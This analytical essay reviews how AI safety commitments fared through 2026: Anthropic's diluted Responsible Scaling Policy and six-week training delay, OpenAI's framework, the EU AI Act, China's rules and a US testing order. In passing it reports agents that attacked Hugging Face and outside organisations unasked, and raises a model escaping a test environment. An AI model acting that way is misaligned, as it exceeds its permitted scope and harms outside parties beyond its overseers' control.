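Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful will set the pace, and the company that stopped will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

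In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Someone could reasonably want Anthropic to keep going if they believe it is more careful than its rivals and that a one-year pause would give those rivals the lead.

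But the argument is weak on the second question. Anthropic conceded in the same document that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer stops and reckless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen, so the company changed its promise because of a forecast. Competition had increased since 2023, but competition was no surprise, since the footnote about rivals was meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

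Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Still, the company replaced the old rules when they were about to become much more burdensome to follow.

Defenders can reply that the policy was never a contract. The 2023 text allowed updates with the board's approval, and Anthropic followed that procedure and announced the change openly. But the company had also said in 2023 that it expected most updates to be incremental, and it had singled out the promise to pause when it described the policy to a government. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical analysis by the widely read AI blogger Mowshowitz, many outsiders concluded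 that Anthropic had broken its commitments. That is arguable, since no model had triggered the pause clause and gone ahead regardless. But the policy was clearly diluted, because it now requires less in the same circumstances, and Anthropic's main reason for the change was strategic.

A harder objection concerns the effect on other developers. If each developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed, each will conclude that stopping is pointless, and nobody will stop. Anthropic's strategy was meant to break this pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in them. The same process can presumably work in reverse. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic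 couldn't.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI had loosened its terms on rivals first. It published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a trial version. Before and after adding safeguards, staff would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

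The second version, of April 2025, reduced the levels to two, "high" and "critical", and based them on what a model can do. A model with high capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and one with critical capability also needs them during development. The new version is not obviously weaker, because a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would need strong safeguards under either version. The main difference is that "sufficiently" leaves more to OpenAI's judgement.

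OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the severe risks its framework tracks is a clearer loss, because the same model faces one fewer test before release. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. It argued that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria for what to track, but that reason concerns how the policy is organised and is little evidence of how persuasive its models were.

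The most important addition lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

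Under these conditions, OpenAI can't use the clause in secret, or merely because it expects a rival to be careless. Anthropic's version is looser. It applies before any rival has done anything wrong, since the duty to stop disappears as soon as the race is close and the others' safeguards are in doubt. But OpenAI still judges for itself whether its conditions are met, and the 2023 version of its framework had no such exception, so the framework is diluted on this point. Here too, the company was preparing for something that might happen.

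### Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it would wait at least six weeks while it improved them. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment.

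In November, Anthropic paused training because its safeguards weren't good enough for the next model. The 2023 policy would have required something very similar, but this time no rule obliged the company to pause. It had clarified in April that it remained free to do so whenever it thought fit.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the November delay, but events outside the company had helped to change his mind about speed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had given two reasons for wanting slower progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to them. Fortune (2026) had also reported earlier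 training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, which some in the industry saw as a result of the employees' statement.

He also said that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. They now have plenty to study. This reasoning fits the 2023 policy reasonably well, since that policy called for stopping training only once a model was dangerous and using the time to build specific safeguards. It also means the delay does better on the second question than the February rewrite did. The delay goes beyond what the company's policy requires, and the reasons for caution come from things that AI systems had actually done.

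Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China.

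In the same essay, Amodei announced a second, recurring restraint. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a wait of this kind would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself, so it indicates only the rough size of the delay.

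The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour. Amodei, however, considers a complete halt to development neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely.

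The delay is also hard to reconcile with the February argument that a careful company makes the world less safe by stopping alone, since Anthropic itself stopped alone for six weeks. The best answer is that a company with a lead can pause briefly without falling behind, whereas the 2023 promise had no time limit. That is fair, but it suggests that Anthropic could have kept a limited duty to pause, perhaps for up to two or three months whenever its safeguards fell short, instead of making the duty depend so heavily on its rivals.

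Outsiders also have trouble checking what the delay consists of. One commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that outside evaluators now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They may be able to tell. Amodei has said he would extend the delay if necessary, but he has not published a standard that the model's security and alignment must meet before training starts. In January, the public will therefore learn when the pause ended but not whether it achieved its purpose.

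In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic made a single decision to delay and did not restore the rule, so the 2023 promise does not count as "adopted again". As of early December 2026, its policy is still diluted, although its conduct is more cautious than the policy requires. A promise is most useful when the people who made it would rather not keep it, and the company can end this pause at any time.

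## Survived: the laws of the European Union and China

Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, but not the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that bring a new general-purpose AI model to the European market to document it. Companies with the most powerful models must also address risks such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that don't comply. Negotiators wrote most of these rules in the year after ChatGPT's release. China's rules for generative AI date from the same year and were still in force at the end of 2025.

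### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated the uses of AI. It banned a few and set strict requirements for a list of "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications, where a bad system could harm people's safety or rights. Neither group covered a model with no particular use. Lee and Chaudhry, in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, call the proposal "conspicuously devoid" of references to general-purpose AI, and add that few people outside the field had heard of such AI at the time.

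Member governments started to fill the gap well before ChatGPT. In May 2022 they discussed a French draft that defined general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the Council settled its position on 18 November. Ministers formally adopted the text on 6 December. ChatGPT came out between those two dates, too late to have shaped the Council's position.

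The Council's text covered general-purpose AI only indirectly. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to a general-purpose system that became part of a high-risk one, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the impact in detail and written an implementing act, which is a secondary rule that fills in the details of a law (*Council of EU*, 2022). Developers therefore could not know in 2022 what they would eventually have to do.

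ChatGPT's popularity then surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position with separate rules for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts. Developers would have had to comply before releasing a model, regardless of its later use. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* predicted that under such a law, models like GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market immediately.

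On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy, the three largest member states, came out strongly against the Parliament's approach, as Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* recounts. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) still listed foundation models among the open topics for the last round of talks in December.

The compromise gave every general-purpose model fairly light duties and added stricter ones for the most capable. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* attributes this two-tier approach to the Commission and suggests that it came from the Digital Services Act, an EU law that puts heavier duties on the largest online platforms.

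The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which places it in the stricter tier. Models can also enter the tier in other ways, but the compute threshold is the most concrete criterion, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so it covers many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two above 10^26. In July 2024, only Inflection-2 had officially crossed the EU's threshold, though GPT-4 and a few others probably had too. The paper forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. A rule negotiated with a handful of models in mind may therefore end up covering well over a hundred, unless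 the Commission uses its power to move the threshold.

The parts of the Act can be sorted by age as follows:

| Part of the Act | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses and high-risk uses | In the Commission's proposal of April 2021 | Negotiators changed the lists |
| General-purpose AI inside high-risk systems | In the Council's text of November 2022, with the requirements left for later | Direct duties on model developers took its place |
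| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for all general-purpose models | Nothing | Parliament's position of June 2023 and the December deal |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Nothing | December deal |
| Codes of practice for model developers | Nothing | December deal, after the objections of Germany, France and Italy |
| Commission's power to supervise and fine model developers | Nothing | December deal |

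### The first year without fines

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties on general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission had published guidelines on who had to comply, which it announced in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

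The developer of any such model must keep documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers. Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Biden's reporting rule covered some of the same dangers, but it only required companies to tell the government about them, while the EU also requires companies to reduce them.

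A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still obey the law and find another way to show that it does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

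For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. According to EUbusiness, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. GPT-4, the 2023 model that did much to bring about the rules, was therefore not yet subject to them in 2026.

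On the first audit date, then, this part of the Act had survived, but only as duties without penalties.

### Enforcement from August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information, request access to a model in order to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can also tell a company to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

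The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents developers of general-purpose AI models, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

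Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described those questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published their training summary.

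Several of these questions overlap with the promises to the White House, but companies can't withhold details of their security from the Commission by saying they have to stay secret. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send another, and it can fine the company if that one also goes unanswered.

OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act that its agents attacked Hugging Face, Euractiv reported. In October the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation into agents that hacked outside organisations, and asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment.

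The doubt is reasonable because EU product law mostly applies once a company puts something on the market, and a model under test may not be on the market yet. The Council's 2022 text had also exempted AI used only for research and development. Legislators in 2022 and 2023 mostly pictured harm from released products, not from an agent attacking a real company during an internal test. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, had already criticised the Act for defining systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. They think this definition largely ignores how unpredictably failures can spread through connected systems.

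The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of whether it will impose any later.

### Who does the enforcing

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Virkkunen had earlier told the Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Britain's institute has a larger technical team but cannot compel companies to act.

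Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted them to focus on the few developers with the most capable models, which seems right for a team of that size. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that at least 160 staff be supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

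The office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and a secure channel for developers' employees to report violations. The channel may matter most, because a small office can't watch what happens inside a lab.

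The EU also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Most of the developers in the stricter tier are American, so the Commission has to expect the same response to any large fine under the AI Act.

### The high-risk rules move to 2027 and 2028

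The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems six days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission still got its powers over general-purpose models that day.

The Commission had proposed the change on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI part and rushed it through so that it would take effect before the August deadline. The regulation entered into force on 27 July.

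| High-risk systems | Examples | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Hiring, education, credit, policing, migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Embedded in products | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay lasts longer for some systems than the table suggests. In general, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start can stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Suppose that in November 2027 a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without complying. The regulation also explicitly exempts later units of the same type if at least one was sold before the deadline.

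Under other EU changes, companies must now "support" their staff's understanding of AI, where before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. AI features that only assist users or improve performance no longer make a product high-risk unless their failure could endanger people. The EU also moved machinery to a separate set of rules, which the Commission still has to write.

Other changes made the law stricter. The EU banned AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The regulation lists these as two prohibitions, while the European Commission's *AI Act* lists them as one, the ninth, which takes effect in December 2026. A developer breaks the ban by selling a system intended for such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them because it lacks reasonable safeguards.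 The EU also extended the AI Office's supervision to more products built on general-purpose models and to AI inside the largest online platforms.

By early December 2026 the high-risk part of the Act had been weakened. A new hiring program sold that month did not have to meet requirements that the original law would have imposed on it. At the end of 2025 those requirements were intact but did not yet apply, and delaying them was only a proposal.

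The EU gave practical reasons in the regulation for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Starting the duties without standards would have left companies guessing how to comply. The EU had learned that its own preparations were behind schedule, but nothing about whether biased hiring software was less harmful than it had thought in 2021. Better preparation would have reduced the need for a delay, though an EU that had become less worried about such harms might also have used the missing standards as an excuse. The fixed new dates are slight evidence that the EU had not lost interest, since the original proposal would have tied the start to the readiness of the standards.

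### How well the contrast holds

The older part of the law was postponed, while the part written in the surprise window took effect on time. Lawfare confirms that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. This is the opposite of what one would expect if hurried rules were generally the first to be dropped or delayed, but the comparison needs some care.

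Much of the older law has taken effect. The first eight bans started in February 2025. The duty on chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which also dates from the 2021 proposal, started in August 2026. Generative systems already on the market got four extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output. Only the high-risk requirements moved to 2027 and 2028, but that is a large exception because they were the core of the original proposal.

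The direct duties on developers of general-purpose systems, the stricter tier and the fines, all of which the Commission now enforces, came after ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not put the subject on the agenda, however. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* points out that by late 2022 the member states had already agreed that these developers should carry some obligations. But the Council's version would have borrowed its requirements from the high-risk rules and waited for an implementing act. If the negotiators had kept it, the general-purpose rules would probably have been delayed by the same missing standards as everything else.

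The objection about softening is stronger. The rules that survived are considerably milder than the ones the Parliament voted for in June 2023, when alarm was near its height. Developers of ordinary models only had to do paperwork, and the codes of practice entered the law only after three governments had asked for self-regulation. This doesn't count as dilution, because the measure adopted in the surprise window was the December deal, not the Parliament's opening position. But the softening may explain why the rules lasted. Companies had less reason to fight a law they could comply with by signing a code, which most of them were willing to do. A version that forced GPT-3 off the market might well have been on the Omnibus list in 2025.

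The two parts also differ in how many organizations they depend on, which has little to do with when they were written. To start the high-risk rules, the EU needed standards bodies, product assessors and authorities in 27 countries, and thousands of companies would have had to comply. For the general-purpose rules, it needed one office in Brussels, a code of practice and the cooperation of a few dozen developers. I think this explains most of the contrast. It also makes the European case weaker evidence about surprise than it first appears, because legislators could have written rules with a single enforcer in a calm year.

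### China's interim measures

China acted sooner than the EU and with less debate. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft of its rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final version in July. Kolt and colleagues classify the rules as binding obligations on providers of generative AI services.

The measures apply to services that the public in mainland China can use. A company or university that develops a model only for its own research is exempt. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, get consent to use personal data, respect intellectual property and take steps against discrimination. They must also label AI-generated images and video, stop minors from becoming overly dependent on the service, and handle complaints. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must remove it, retrain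 or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.

Illegal content includes political content. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate anything that incites people to overthrow the state or harms China's image. Safety meant something different at Bletchley, and many people outside China would call much of this censorship. But a regulator that must see a chatbot's test results before its public release could also ask for results on biological weapons.

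The rules have the most force at registration. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that covers almost any public chatbot. In practice the provider applies to the cyberspace office of its province, which examines the documents, tests the model and passes the application to the national regulator. An app that merely connects to a registered model needs only a simpler local registration.

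A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content. At least 500 must be questions the model ought to refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. There must also be at least 500 questions it ought to answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. The second test is sensible, since a model could pass the first by refusing everything.

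The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The registration system evidently operates, and it has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing many models. These figures don't measure how many applications the regulator rejected or how many companies weakened a product to get approval, so it is hard to say how much the rules have hindered companies.

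The objections to the European case also apply to China. The filing system comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, and the labelling duty comes from rules on "deep synthesis", or deepfakes, that officials had finished just before ChatGPT came out. The regulator also softened its April 2023 draft, which required generated content to be true and accurate and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. In the final version, it required only effective measures to improve accuracy and dropped the three-month limit.

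Later rules have added to the measures. Since September 2025, providers have had to add both visible labels and hidden metadata to AI-generated content. The 2024 testing document became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to mention AI for the first time, but the new article, effective January 2026, mostly sets out general support for AI development, ethics rules and risk monitoring.

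China still had not passed a general AI law by the end of 2025. Kolt and colleagues expected the interim measures to give way to a draft law that first circulated in March 2024, but that draft came from legal scholars rather than the government. The government had listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only more general work on AI legislation.

The measures therefore count as surviving at the end of 2025, despite the word "interim" in their name. If a general law eventually replaces them and keeps the registration system, that should count as survival too. The regulator could also scrap them on its own authority, but so far it has had little reason to, since they give it control over what chatbots can say and Chinese developers have kept releasing competitive models under them.

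## Adopted again: US testing, pledges and state laws

China's regulator can test a chatbot before the public uses it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump asked American developers for similar, but voluntary, early access to their most capable models. He had revoked Biden's order, with its mandatory reports, about sixteen months earlier. In September 2026 six companies signed safety promises at the White House, and by then three states had passed laws on frontier AI. Much of the 2023 agenda was back in some form, but the federal part was narrower and more secret.

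### From Claude Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model whose cyber abilities caused alarm. A model that can find security flaws can help attackers as well as the programmers who want to fix them, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. Anthropic released Mythos only partially. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reported in early May that safety concerns had mounted since the announcement, although the administration had until then seemed to favour leaving AI companies alone.

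The administration changed direction quickly. On 4 May, reports emerged that it was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, meaning government approval before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed the next day.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", apparently meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Twelve days later he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409. It gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the abandoned draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier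 models*.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
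2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

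The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government's access could start on 2 August.

The rest of the order shows what the head start is for. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can find software flaws and distribute patches. Officials must also help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures suit a model like Mythos, since a few weeks are enough to patch at least some of the flaws it finds.

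Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. By June, then, the text had expressly ruled out an idea that was under discussion in early May.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the second step because the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the test is badly designed, no qualified outsider is in a position to notice. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. That seems modest, since early access to such a model is a commercial advantage as well as a security measure.

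### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

More companies saw the framework at a White House meeting the next day. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The framework may not have been quite complete. According to the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

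Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one detail of the framework in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*: it would exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap in a scheme for giving defenders a head start, because a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The reporting rule proposed under Biden's order had applied to any model above its compute threshold.

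Smaller AI developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Campaigners who agree on little else were unhappy too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was signed by both Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours strong regulation, and Americans for Prosperity, which usually opposes it. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts of the framework, but they wanted to know its standards, its structure and how the process would run. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

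The letter is dated 9 September. CBS News (2026) reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government handed over 132 pages of records that month. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

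Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. That reason doesn't justify secrecy about how long the government keeps a model, which staff can use it, or how a developer can contest a decision.

### How voluntary the access is

Two events in June 2026 give reason to doubt the word "voluntary". 高 reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, each individually approved by officials.

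Neither step relied on the June order, which gives no such power. But a company deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme will remember what the same government did to Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Chinese outlet that the result was a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray expected milder pressure in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), writing that companies could come to feel they have to accept the review periods and the trusted-partner tier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a licensing system already exists in practice, and wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model.

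The two interventions in one month show that officials could stop a release without a licensing law. Calling this a "licensing system" is somewhat overstated, because there was no general rule that every model needs approval. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it applied and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. They argued that companies needed clear public rules from Congress instead of directives that keep changing.

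### The orders of 2023 and 2026 compared

The administration presents its approach as different in kind from Biden's. In the June order, Trump took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration and promised to work with industry. The two orders differ as follows:

| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute, with a published threshold | Cyber ability, measured by a classified benchmark |
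| Compulsion | Developers had to report; no licence | Developers may take part; a clause rules out licensing |
| Risks that bring a model under it | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Reports on plans, security and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Agency in charge | Department of Commerce | NSA decides on models; Treasury and Homeland Security share the design work |
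| Publicity | Public criteria and a public draft rule | Benchmark and thresholds classified; framework withheld |

The administration has a point about compulsion, since Biden ordered companies to answer questions and Trump did not. But the two don't differ on licensing, because the 2023 order didn't require a licence either. And the directive to Anthropic in June 2026 went further than anything the government did to a company under Biden's reporting rules. Under those rules, the government could make a developer fill in a survey but not take a model offline. The bureau that sent the directive would also have collected those reports.

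The new trigger is better in one respect. Training compute was only a proxy for dangerous abilities, while a benchmark measures one of those abilities directly, so a model can't escape attention just because it took little compute to train. The drawback is that officials learn less in advance. A developer can report in March that it will start a huge training run in June, but nobody can test the model until at least part of the training is done.

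Access to the model is also more useful than a report on it, because the government's experts can try attacks that the developer never thought of. But the June order covers only cyber risk. Suppose a developer trains a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a virus. In 2024, the developer had to report on such a model if it was large enough. As of December 2026, the order doesn't cover it, and any government testing depends on the separate agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which cover biological weapons.

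Strictly speaking, "adopted again" describes only part of the federal record. The government has regained its early view of the most capable models for one kind of danger, but it has not restored the duty to report. Pre-deployment testing never stopped, so the term doesn't apply to it.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

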